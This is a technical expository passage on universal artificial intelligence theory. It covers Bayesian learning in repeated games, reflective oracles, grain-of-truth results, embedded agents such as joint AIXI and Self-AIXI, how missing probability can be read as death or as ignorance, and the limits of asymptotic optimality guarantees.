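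The main step is that each player's forecasts become accurate along the path of play, as with AIXI's on-policy convergence. Each player then chooses a best response to nearly correct forecasts. Players can stay wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes, but the observed play still looks like an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the players cooperate forever, which is an equilibrium of the repeated game even though defecting is always better in a single round.

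### The impossibility results

Kalai and Lehrer's condition is difficult to satisfy without assuming the answer. Nachbar (1997) showed in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that in many repeated games, players who optimize under sufficiently diverse beliefs each choose a strategy that the opponent "was certain would not be played". The 2003 version extends this to players who randomize and who optimize only approximately.

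It concerns two players who discount future rewards, see all past moves and have finitely many moves to choose from. Each player has a set of strategies, which we can think of as those the opponent considers possible. Nachbar places three conditions on the two sets:

- Learnability: if both players follow strategies from the sets, each player's forecasts of the next move become accurate, except in a vanishing share of rounds.
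- Consistency: for every ε > 0, each player's set contains a strategy that stays within ε of the best response to that player's beliefs, in every situation the player considers reachable.
- Diversity: every strategy in a set has a deterministic counterpart in the same set, which only makes moves that the original makes with probability above some fixed ξ > 0. Also, for any deterministic strategy in one set and any rule that translates that player's moves into the opponent's, the opponent's set contains a deterministic strategy that plays the translated moves in nearly all rounds.

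No beliefs satisfy all three conditions if the players are impatient enough and neither has a move that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the opponent does. For some games, no beliefs satisfy them at any discount factor γ < 1. In these games, the best reward a player can guarantee with a fixed move is lower than the reward it can get by responding optimally to the opponent's most damaging mixture of moves. In matching pennies, these rewards are 0 and 1/2.

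Nachbar proves this by giving each strategy an "evil twin". In matching pennies, the evil twin of a deterministic strategy for player 2 is a strategy for player 1 that always matches it. Diversity ensures that player 2 considers the twin possible, and learnability ensures that player 2 would learn to predict it if player 1 played it. Player 2 would then expect almost nothing from continuing with its original strategy but at least 1/2 from switching to a best response, so the original strategy is not optimal.

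Randomizing does not avoid this problem. If a random strategy is within ε of optimal, its deterministic counterpart is within ε/((1 − γ)ξ) of optimal. With γ = 0.9, ξ = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.2. But the counterpart has an evil twin that makes it fall short by about 1/2, so the random strategy cannot be within 0.01 of optimal.

Many natural sets satisfy the diversity condition, including the set of all strategies that Turing machines can carry out, with or without random numbers. A set that contains only the strategy of tossing a fair coin satisfies learnability and consistency in matching pennies, but not diversity. It excludes even an opponent who always shows heads. Nachbar concludes that consistent beliefs must include some kind of equilibrium assumption, though they need not single out one strategy.

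Such beliefs may still be reasonable. In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) argues that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy in the set. This weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, where players benefit from choosing the same action.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, place no restrictions on the players' priors or learning rules, but make the rewards uncertain. Before play begins, each player's reward for each outcome permanently changes by an independent random amount drawn from a continuous distribution on an interval around zero. Everyone knows the distribution, but each player sees only its own rewards. The players observe all past moves and maximize expected discounted reward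 given their forecasts, which cannot depend on rewards they do not know.

In some games of this kind, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict its opponent, meaning that the average squared error of the player's forecasts of the next move does not tend to zero. Play also fails to approach a Nash equilibrium. Both results hold whatever the players believe at the start.

The reasoning is simplest for players who care only about the next reward. Suppose player 1 gets 1.03 for a match on heads and 1 for a match on tails. It is indifferent only if it expects player 2 to play heads with probability exactly 1/2.03. Player 1 makes one forecast after each possible history, and there are only countably many histories. If the rewards are drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that any of these forecasts makes player 1 exactly indifferent is zero. The same holds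 for player 2, so neither player ever randomizes. They therefore cannot both predict well, because each would foresee the other's move and the player about to lose would switch to the other side of the coin.

An outside observer may still see equilibrium frequencies. The players who believed in biased coins show heads about half the time in the long run, but they never learn to predict each other's moves.

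### An oracle for machines that consult it

If players try to predict each other by running each other's programs, each program will simulate the other forever. An oracle that decides whether ordinary programs halt would not help, because it cannot generally predict machines that use the oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a hypothetical oracle that answers questions about machines with access to that same oracle.

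Each query consists of a machine T, which may toss coins and outputs 0 or 1, and a threshold p. A reflective oracle follows three rules:

1. If T outputs 1 with a probability above p, the oracle answers 1.
2. If T outputs 1 with a probability below p, the oracle answers 0.
3. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random.

Let T be a machine that queries the oracle on whether T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always returned 1, T would always output 0, so the correct answer would be 0. If it always returned 0, T would always output 1, so the correct answer would be 1.

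Suppose the oracle answers 1 with probability q, so that T outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is above 1/2, T outputs 1 less than half the time, so rule 2 requires q = 0. If q is below 1/2, T outputs 1 more than half the time, so rule 1 requires q = 1. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, because T then outputs 1 exactly half the time and rule 3 allows the oracle to answer at random. If T used a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7.

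A machine may also fail to halt. If it outputs 1 with probability 0.4, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle answers 1 for thresholds below 0.4 and 0 for thresholds above 0.7. The oracle can switch answers anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7, which amounts to dividing the 0.3 probability of running forever between the two outputs.

The oracle's answers affect what the machines do, which in turn determines which answers are correct. A fixed-point theorem, similar to the one used to prove that Nash equilibria exist, shows that some set of answers is consistent for all machines at once.

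An agent with two actions can use a single query to choose between them. Suppose the actions have expected rewards u(1) and u(0), both between 0 and 1. The agent asks whether a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2

does so more than half the time, and takes the action that the oracle names. If the rewards are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle names action 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2, and the oracle may choose at random.

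In matching pennies, let x and y be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads. Player 1's expected reward is y for heads and 1 − y for tails, so its machine outputs 1 with probability y. Player 2's machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If y were above 1/2, the oracle would make player 1 always show heads (x = 1) and then make player 2 always show tails (y = 0), contradicting the assumption that y is above 1/2. Values of y below 1/2 fail in the same way, and so does any x other than 1/2. The only consistent result is x = y = 1/2, the Nash equilibrium.

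Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such players always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for each equilibrium there is a reflective oracle under which they play it. The players need no separate source of randomness, because the oracle's answers provide it.

### A class that contains its own Bayesian agents

Those players know the game and one another's programs. Leike and colleagues extended the idea to agents who have to learn. They fix one reflective oracle and consider every environment that a program with access to it can generate. Where a program might not halt, the oracle's answers fill in the missing probability. The construction then has three steps:

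1. A program can list all the programs in the class. Using the oracle, it can therefore compute a Bayesian mixture over all of them, so the mixture is itself an environment in the class.
2. With the oracle, a program can calculate the optimal value of each action under the mixture to any desired precision.
3. Approximation alone cannot settle which action is better if the two values are equal. But the agent can ask the oracle about a machine that outputs 1 with probability (V⋆(ξ, hα) − V⋆(ξ, hβ) + 1)/2, and take action α or β according to the answer.

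A program with access to the oracle can carry out the resulting Bayes-optimal policy, so an environment that combines a computable game with other such agents also belongs to the class. Every such agent has a grain of truth, even when it faces agents as powerful as itself. Reflective oracles can serve the same purpose in AIQI's convergence theorem.

The copying strategy that ruled out computable players no longer works. It can ask the oracle the same question as player 2, but the oracle answers each call independently, so when player 2 is indifferent and the oracle answers at random with equal probabilities, it matches player 2 only half the time.

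Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, explain why this does not contradict the impossibility results. The class violates the first part of Nachbar's diversity condition, which requires every policy to have a deterministic counterpart. One policy without such a counterpart works through a list of all programs. At step t, it uses the oracle to find what program t would most likely do, then does the opposite. Any deterministic policy in the class is program t for some t, and at step t it takes an action to which this policy gives probability zero.

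Foster and Young's theorem does not apply because the class is countable, so it cannot include rewards with arbitrary real-valued changes. The oracle can also make two actions exactly equal in value by the way it divides missing probability. This does not show that real players would encounter such ties.

### Why the oracle is computable only in the limit

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers. If one could, a machine T could use it to estimate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1 when asked whether T outputs 1 more than half the time. Suppose T outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. T's output is certain because T calculates this probability instead of calling the oracle, so the oracle must give a definite, correct answer. The estimate is accurate enough to identify that answer, but T then outputs the opposite, which is a contradiction.

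Leike and colleagues construct a reflective oracle that is limit computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its guess for each of the oracle's answers and the guesses converge to the correct one, but nobody can tell when a guess is close enough. At stage k, the program assigns probabilities to the first k queries in multiples of 2^(−k). It then runs the machines in those queries for k steps and checks whether the assignment violates the oracle's rules. If it does not, the program extends the assignment to the next query at a finer resolution. If no extension passes the check, the program goes back and tries another assignment.

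Each stage has only finitely many assignments, so the program revises each stage only finitely often and eventually settles on a consistent oracle. But the first ten queries alone have about 10^30 possible assignments, and an assignment that passes every check up to stage 1,000 may fail later.

### Dogmatic players who never reach equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer assume that players know the rules of the game. An agent that has to learn the rules can have a grain of truth and still never approach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian agents that play matching pennies without knowing it. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails while player 2 always shows heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins one third.

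Either player could win every round by changing its strategy. Player 1 could always show heads, and player 2 could repeat tails, tails, heads. But each has a dogmatic prior that makes deviating seem too risky, even for player 2, which wins only one round in three.

Both priors give positive weight to the opponent's actual policy, and both players learn to predict their own rewards accurately. But they are wrong about what would happen if they deviated. In Kalai and Lehrer's setting, a player who can predict the opponent's next move also knows the reward for each possible reply. Here, the players believe the environment might punish a change of strategy, and they never test this.

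Thompson sampling avoids the problem because it keeps exploring. In any environment in the class, its expected gap to the best attainable value tends to zero. The class contains every environment that the other agents and the game can create together, so this guarantee applies to each agent separately.

So for every ε > 0, the probability that an agent's policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. For example, if the expected gap has fallen to 0.001, the chance that the gap exceeds 0.05 is at most 2%. This holds for any number of agents in any computable game, and the agents' policies can be limit computable.

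The resulting equilibrium can be bad for the agents. Asymptotic optimality ignores past mistakes, so two agents that have led each other into a trap count as being in equilibrium. The agents also need not respond well after moves that nobody makes. Leike and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because agents can't learn about parts of an environment they never interact with. The theorem also gives no bound on how long the agents take to come close to equilibrium.

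### Known and unknown games

The 2016 paper suggested that its class would also satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in a known repeated game. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of that paper's three authors, construct the required class of strategies and prove the claim, after finding that the 2016 paper had done neither. Their main addition is a strategy ζ that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. ζ gives every sequence of moves at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability it has under any other strategy in the class, so a player can use ζ as its model of an unknown opponent.

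Constructing ζ is difficult because universal prior weights usually add up to less than 1, and a program can approximate them only from below. To turn them into proper probabilities for the next move, the program for ζ divides by the probability that ζ itself assigns to the moves so far. The program gets this number by querying the oracle about the program's own description, so it doesn't have to simulate itself.

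If every player models the others with ζ and chooses a Bayes-optimal strategy from the class, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to any computable repeated game. In matching pennies with γ close to 0, the players come to choose heads and tails with nearly equal probabilities, without any added exploration. A Bayesian agent always has a deterministic best response, but that response may lie outside the class, and the best response found with the oracle may be random. Wyeth and colleagues also correct an earlier claim by showing that the players need not know that the others are Bayesian.

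For unknown games, the grain of truth has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form requires only that a player's beliefs give positive probability to every event that can occur. The stronger form requires the prior to give positive weight to the exact environment the player faces. Thompson sampling needs the stronger form because it draws complete environments from its posterior.

With this condition, they give a fuller proof of the 2016 convergence result for extensive-form games, in which players move in sequence and consequences can depend on the entire history. The game need not repeat, players may have different sets of actions, and no player has to know at the start that the others exist. But the proof requires prior weights that sum to 1 and that a program can compute to any desired precision with the oracle's help. AIXI's usual weights 2^(−K(ν)) don't satisfy this, and an agent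 that tried to sample from them might never finish drawing an environment.

All these results also assume that the players share one reflective oracle. Suppose two agents repeatedly choose left or right and get a reward only if they choose the same side. "Always left" and "always right" are both equilibria, and different reflective oracles can lead to different ones, so an agent whose oracle favors left may meet one whose oracle favors right. The first agent's class contains every computable policy, whichever oracle the agent uses, but it may not contain a policy that depends on a different oracle. In that case, the first agent's prior has no grain of truth.

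Wyeth and colleagues find a shared oracle hard to justify in general, but suggest that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

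## Environments that contain the agent

A reflective oracle lets an agent reason about other agents as powerful as itself, but the agent is still separate from its environment. AIXI also assumes this separation, so nothing that happens in its environment can change the rule by which it chooses its next action. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating the player.

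But a physical agent runs on a computer inside its world, so critics expect AIXI to neglect damage to its hardware, misjudge copies of itself and overlook changes to its program.

### What an outside agent gets wrong

Changes to the agent's program are the easiest case to calculate. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.5 at every step until it presses a button, which gives 0 at that step. After the press, action 1 gives 1 and action 0 gives 0, but the press also rewrites the robot's program so that it takes action 0 forever. If AIXI controls the robot, knows the reward rule and has γ = 0.9, it plans to press the button and then always take action 1, which it values at 0.9. Instead, the robot receives 0 forever after the press. AIXI makes this mistake because its formula takes a maximum over all later actions, as if AIXI would still be choosing them.

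AIXI's environment class contains an environment in which every reward after the press is 0, whatever the agent does. This environment predicts the robot's rewards correctly, so AIXI can represent the consequences of the change, though not the change itself. But nothing AIXI perceives before the press distinguishes this environment from the one that rewards action 1, and after the press AIXI no longer controls the robot.

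Hardware damage raises a similar problem. One program in AIXI's class can represent a crushed computer as a trap that gives zero reward. Another can simulate the physical world, including the computer. To count as an environment, this second program has to replace the simulated computer's output with the actions that AIXI supplies. If it keeps doing this after the computer is crushed, it predicts that a robot arm controlled by AIXI will keep moving as AIXI directs. Which prediction gets more weight depends on the lengths of the programs, so AIXI's definition alone does not settle whether it would protect its computer.

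The standard example for copies is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. Suppose again that each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. An agent that treats its opponent as a separate part of the environment assumes that the opponent cooperates with some probability p, whatever the agent does. Cooperating is worth 0.6p and defecting is worth 0.2 + 0.8p, so the agent defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 0.2 instead of 0.6.

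Whether this is a mistake depends on one's decision theory. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects, and cooperating does not cause the copy to cooperate. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. An agent facing its copy would be glad to learn that it had cooperated, because that means the copy cooperates too.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

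The most direct way to put the agent inside its hypotheses is to let each hypothesis predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent of this kind, joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's universal distribution M to the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts. To plan, it extracts predictions about percepts by conditioning on the history h and the next action a:

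M(e | ha) = M(hae) / M(ha)

Joint AIXI then follows a policy that maximizes expected reward under these predictions. Wyeth and Hutter note that others had usually assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail.

Joint AIXI follows a form of evidential decision theory, because it treats an action as evidence about which program is generating the history. Suppose only two programs remain, each with weight 1/2. The first takes action 1 with probability 0.9 and always gives a reward of 1. The second takes action 1 with probability 0.1 and always gives a reward of 0. The action doesn't affect the reward in either program. But taking action 1 raises the first program's weight to 0.9, while taking action 0 lowers it to 0.1. Joint AIXI therefore values the next reward at 0.9 after action 1 and at 0.1 after action 0, and chooses action 1. A mixture like AIXI's, which updates only on percepts,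 would value both at 0.5.

### An environment that repeats the agent's action

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI's predictions in a very simple environment with two actions, 0 and 1, no observations, and a reward equal to the action just taken. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to the correct rewards so far tends to zero.

The proof adapts a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane on predicting selected bits of a sequence. Their motivation was supervised learning, where the examples may be unpredictable but each label follows from its example by a simple rule. They showed that even if every second bit repeats the bit before it, the probability that the universal distribution gives to the repeated bit need not converge to 1, and can be below some fixed number less than 1 at infinitely many steps. If that number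 is 0.9, then after 132 such steps the model has given the correct rewards a combined probability of less than one in a million, and that probability keeps falling.

AIXI's own mixture cannot fail in this way. If the repeating environment has a prior weight of 2^(−20), the mixture gives the correct rewards a total probability of at least 2^(−20), whatever actions the agent takes. AIXI's hypotheses do not have to predict the actions, so they lose no weight when the actions are surprising.

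In joint AIXI, the agent's own actions can shift weight toward programs that predict rewards wrongly. Suppose one program chooses each action by a coin toss and repeats it as the reward. It predicts every reward perfectly but gives any particular sequence of 20 actions a probability of only about one in a million. If another program predicts all 20 actions with certainty, its weight relative to the first grows by a factor of about a million, and it may then print a wrong reward or nothing at all. A well-chosen sequence of actions can keep giving weight to such programs, but the sequence has to be uncomputable. Otherwise the whole history would be computable and the universal distribution would learn it.

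For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter caution that their result treats the actions as if an adversary had chosen them, and that joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. In the repeating environment, the best policy is to take action 1 forever. An agent that does so produces a computable history, and its predictions become accurate. The theorem therefore doesn't show that joint AIXI earns less than it could, even in this environment.

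There is also no theorem that joint AIXI does well. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that joint AIXI is probably not lower semicomputable. Its history may then lie outside its own class of hypotheses, where the usual convergence theorem does not apply.

### Restoring the missing probability

The universal distribution is a semimeasure, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next symbols can sum to less than 1. Solomonoff's normalization corrects this by dividing each probability by their sum. If the model gives the correct reward a probability of 0.60 and the wrong one 0.01, leaving 0.39 missing, the normalized probability of the correct reward is 0.60/0.61, or about 0.98.

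Wyeth and Hutter show that in deterministic environments, the normalized probability of the actual next percept tends to 1 whatever actions the agent takes, provided that the percepts never stop. This implies that even without normalization, the ratio of the wrong reward's probability to the correct one's tends to zero. The unnormalized model's error is therefore that it keeps assigning probability to the possibility that no further percept will arrive, not that it comes to predict wrong rewards.

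The repair's guarantee is weaker than AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments with random percepts, though the question is open, and they have no bound on how fast the predictions improve. Like AIXI's on-policy convergence, it applies only to the actions the agent takes.

Wyeth and Hutter also describe a different mixture, which extracts the environment from each joint hypothesis before averaging and then updates the weights only on percepts. Up to a constant factor, it gives every sequence of percepts at least the probability that AIXI's mixture does, so it learns the repeating environment whatever actions the agent takes. In the example with two programs, it values both actions at 0.5. Some evidential reasoning remains, because M is itself one of the joint hypotheses, and the environment extracted from M is the one that joint AIXI uses. They do not analyze the resulting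 agent in detail.

### Missing probability as death

An agent outside its environment can represent its own end if missing probability means that no more percepts will come. In 2016, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter equated it with the probability of death. According to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), the three showed that it is equivalent to the chance of entering an inescapable state with zero reward.

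On this reading, the reward scale determines how the agent regards death. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which action 1 gives a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 has value 1. Always taking action 2 has value

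2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

because the reward at step t has discount weight 2^(−t) and arrives with probability 2^(−t). The agent plays safe.

In a world without death, subtracting the same amount from every reward changes no decision, because it lowers the value of every policy equally. Here it changes the decision, because death still counts as 0 while the rewards for surviving fall. If we subtract 0.6, the rewards become 0.4 and 1.4. Action 1 is then worth 0.4 and action 2 about 0.47, so the agent takes the risk.

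With negative rewards, death is the best possible outcome. Suppose the safe action gives −1 and the dangerous one −2. Always taking the dangerous action has value −2/3, which is better than the −1 from always taking the safe action. The agent accepts the lower reward because the dangerous action may end the interaction. Martin and colleagues studied this suicidal behavior. A designer who scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, as in most of the theory, makes death the worst outcome, perhaps without intending to.

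They also studied what such an agent comes to believe about its chances of dying. Under Bayes' rule, each further percept is evidence of safety. After ten steps, a hypothesis that predicts death with probability 1/2 at every step loses a factor of 1,024 in posterior weight relative to one that makes the same predictions without the risk. But a hypothesis that predicts death only later, or only after an untried action, loses no weight. The agent can become confident that its usual actions are safe, but it can't learn that an action is fatal by taking it.

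### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. It may only reflect a defect of the hypotheses, because some programs print a few percepts and then compute forever without printing another, and no algorithm can find and remove all of them from the class.

They therefore propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. A semimeasure then represents a set of ordinary probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations. They evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected value over the set. In the example, the lowest possible reward is 1, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step. This adds 2/3 to the value of always taking action 2, raising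 it to 4/3, and the agent now prefers this action, which it would otherwise have avoided as dangerous.

The table compares both readings with normalization, which here removes the risk altogether.

| Treatment of missing probability | Always action 1 (reward 1) | Always action 2 (reward 2) | Action 1 after subtracting 3 | Action 2 after subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
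| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Normalized | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

The subtraction changes which action is better only under the death reading. Under the ignorance reading, the worst continuation shifts along with the other rewards, so ending the interaction never becomes attractive in itself.

If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the two readings give every policy the same value, because the worst continuation is then zero reward forever, the same as after death. Subtracting 1 from both rewards in the example makes them 0 and 1, and always taking action 2 is then worth 1/3 on either reading. The standard definition of AIXI therefore does not show which reading is right.

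Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify planning for the worst case. They also extend AIXI to utility functions that assign a value to each finite or infinite history, so a designer can specify how good or bad it is for a history to end. The utility function has to be continuous, meaning roughly that events in the distant future can make little difference, because otherwise there may be no optimal policy. For example, if an agent can collect a single undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t at a step t of its choice, it always does better to wait one more step.

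This gives the agent preferences about its own death, but does not make its computer part of the world. An agent that runs outside the world and prefers to avoid death still has to learn from its percepts which events would kill it.

### Agents as bits and agents that predict themselves

In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a more radical change, space-time embedded intelligence. In the most extreme of the several degrees of embedding they described, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. The machine can overwrite these bits like any others, so damage and reprogramming need no special treatment. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embedding, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. AIXI's optimality properties all compare policies that fix how the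 agent will respond to later histories, but the agent's initial program no longer fixes this once the world can rewrite the agent at any step.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues introduced in 2023, stays much closer to AIXI. It has a mixture over environments and a mixture over policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions. At each step, it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will behave as predicted afterwards. It never searches through long plans, but as it observes itself improving on its predicted actions, it comes to predict further improvements, so its choices can come to reflect many steps of planning.

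In 2023, Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's behavior under two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to the class of policies it considers. Wyeth and colleagues later noted that Catt and colleagues had not constructed such a class, and built one using a reflective oracle. The second is that the agent's predictions are reasonable in situations its own policy would not lead to. Wyeth and colleagues call this condition slightly unnatural and say that nobody has shown it to hold for any choice of policies and environments.

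Kim and Lee avoid the second assumption by making Self-AIXI take a random action with a small probability τ, as AIQI does. With two actions and τ = 0.1, the agent follows any given three-step plan with a probability of at least 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If its predictions of its whole future are off by at most one in a million, its estimates along such a plan are off by at most 0.016, because errors along the plan count towards the overall error. As the overall error tends to zero, so does the error on every plan of this length. They conclude that the gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value eventually stays below a tolerance that depends on τ.

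Self-AIXI is only partly embedded. It can infer something about which policy it follows from its own action, but nothing about the environment, because its mixture over policies is independent of its mixture over environments. It would still defect in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Embedded Bayesian agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* couples the two kinds of belief in a single mixture over "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. Joint AIXI has the same basic design, but the paper adds a condition that joint AIXI lacks, a grain of truth. The mixture must give every possible history at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the true universe, which includes the agent, gives it. Under this condition, the agent's predictions of its own actions and percepts converge to the truth.

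The paper satisfies this condition with reflective oracles and with a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, which is a universal predictor that the programs in its own class can consult. The paper proves that such a predictor exists.

Coupled beliefs matter most when the world contains similar agents. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma thinks its opponent is a copy of itself with probability q, and that an opponent who isn't a copy cooperates with probability 1/2 whatever the agent does. If the agent counts its own action as evidence about its opponent's, it values cooperating at 0.3 + 0.3q and defecting at 0.6 − 0.4q, so it cooperates if q is above 3/7.

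A universal prior favors such similarities without any special assumption. A program for a universe with two identical agents has to describe the agent only once. If that description takes 1,000 bits, a program for a universe with two unrelated agents of the same complexity is about 1,000 bits longer. The paper proves that under a Solomonoff prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

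If the grain-of-truth condition holds, these agents converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly a best response to its own beliefs about the universe. Further conditions must hold for them to reach an equilibrium that reflects the true similarities between agents.

### What the choice of machine can still spoil

One of the paper's own designs, the k-step planner, chooses its next k actions freely and assumes that it will then act as its self-model predicts. Under additional assumptions about the mixture, it comes to plan as well as an agent with unlimited foresight. The paper also gives a counterexample showing that universality alone does not guarantee this.

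In the environment, the action "up" gives a reward R as long as the agent has never done anything else. The action "down" gives 0 for the first k steps in a row and 1 at every step after that. Always taking "down" is worth γ^k from the start. Suppose the self-model predicts that the agent will return to "up" after taking "down" k times. The next reward would then be 0, so taking "down" k times is worth at most γ^(k+1). If R lies between γ^(k+1) and γ^k, the planner takes "up" forever, although always taking "down" is worth more.

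For k = 5 and γ = 0.9, the two limits are about 0.53 and 0.59. With R = 0.55, the planner earns 0.55 at every step. An agent that plans without a limit chooses "down", earns nothing for five steps, and then earns 1 at every step after that.

The universal machine must produce the pessimistic self-model. For a tolerance of 0.01, the construction gives eight differently written programs for "always up, in this environment" codes of 1 to 8 bits, so together they hold more than 99% of the weight. These programs lose all their weight once a down occurs, so the machine also gives every other program variants that agree with the environment's rules or return to up after k downs. Each variant is at least seven bits shorter than the program it modifies. The self-model and the environment model then stay close to the intended ones on all the histories that matter to the planner.

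An agent with a dogmatic prior expects a punishment that doesn't exist. This planner instead knows the environment's rules almost exactly, including the reward for persistence, but predicts that it will not persist. It never tests that prediction because it never chooses the action "down".

The result refutes the claim that a planner with a fixed, finite k matches optimal planning under every universal machine. It applies to separate mixtures, as in Self-AIXI (where k = 1), and to the coupled mixture of embedded agents. It does not extend to the embedded best response, which plans without a limit and takes the action "down" under the same machine. The proof builds its machine for a particular k and R, so it does not show that an ordinary machine would cause the failure.

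The size of the loss also depends on which values are compared. The values 0.55 and 1 belong to two agents that have already taken different paths. Asymptotic optimality compares the planner with the best policy from the planner's current position, which is worth 0.59, so the gap is only 0.04. Kim and Lee's exploring version of Self-AIXI closes gaps of this kind if its tolerance is small enough.

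Planning without a limit has its own drawback when the world can change the agent's program. The embedded best response ignores the self-model when it plans. Suppose it controls the robot with the button, and its mixture correctly predicts that the robot will take action 0 after the press. It still values the press at 0.9 because, like AIXI, it assumes that it can take action 1 afterwards. A one-step planner leaves the button alone because it uses the self-model and so expects almost nothing from the press. With γ = 0.9, k-step planners also leave the button alone for every k up to 8. From k = 9 onwards, they press it because they plan over enough later actions that they wrongly assume they can choose.

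## Guarantees that arrive too late or cannot be computed

Most positive results for general environments describe behavior as time goes to infinity. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually acts well, and a Bayesian agent eventually predicts its own rewards. Leike points out that no finite number of steps affects whether an agent is asymptotically optimal, so it "can be arbitrarily lazy" at the start. An agent can therefore meet the definition and still do badly for longer than anyone would run it.

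### A trillion bad actions

Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment under geometric discounting. Suppose a second agent pulls the worst lever for a trillion steps, then erases its memory and runs Inq from the start. The environment from that point on is also computable, because its program only needs an added record of the first trillion steps. Inq's guarantee therefore covers it, and the second agent is strongly asymptotically optimal too, even though it starts to learn only after about 31,700 years at one action per second.

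Discounting gives the most weight to the early steps, which asymptotic optimality ignores. With γ = 0.99, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the value measured from the start. Everything after the trillionth step carries a fraction 0.99^(10^12), a decimal with more than four billion zeros after the point. An agent can follow the policy with the lowest Legg-Hutter score for the first 459 steps and then switch to Inq. This agent is asymptotically optimal, but its Legg-Hutter score is within 0.01 of the minimum.

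A defender can reply that the agent reassesses its prospects at every step. At step 10^12, the next 459 steps again carry 99% of the value measured from that point, and the guarantee applies to that value. This is a fair reply if the designer cares about the distant future, but the designer still does not know when the good period begins.

Regret counts the early steps, but sublinear regret forgives them as well, since a trillion wasted steps add at most a trillion to the total. Leike proves that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in recoverable environments, where the effect of early mistakes on the best attainable value fades with time. The effective horizon must also grow more slowly than t. The proof bounds the average regret after m steps by

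R(m)/m ≤ [ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H · (1+ε)/(1−ε) ] / m

where H is the effective horizon at step m, and t₀ is a step from which the agent's expected discounted shortfall stays below ε. If t₀ is a trillion, the bound is empty for the first trillion steps. The theorem provides no way to find t₀.

### Why nobody can name a date

No proof could give such a date for the class of all computable environments. In the earlier example, the safe action, up, always gives 1/2, while down gives 0 either forever or until some step T, when it starts to give 1. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose that at step T an agent is within 0.01 of optimal in the world where down never pays. Its future choices of down then carry at most 2% of the total discounted weight.

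In the world where down becomes the better action at step T, the agent has seen the same rewards so far and has the same plans. If it first tries down after τ more steps, its value is at most 1/2 + 1/2 · 0.9^τ. The 2% limit keeps the expected value of 0.9^τ at or below 0.2, so the agent's value is at most 0.6, while the optimal value is 1. Therefore, for every T, an agent that does well at step T in one world is at least 0.4 below optimal at the same step in another, so there is no single step by which it is guaranteed to do well in all these worlds.

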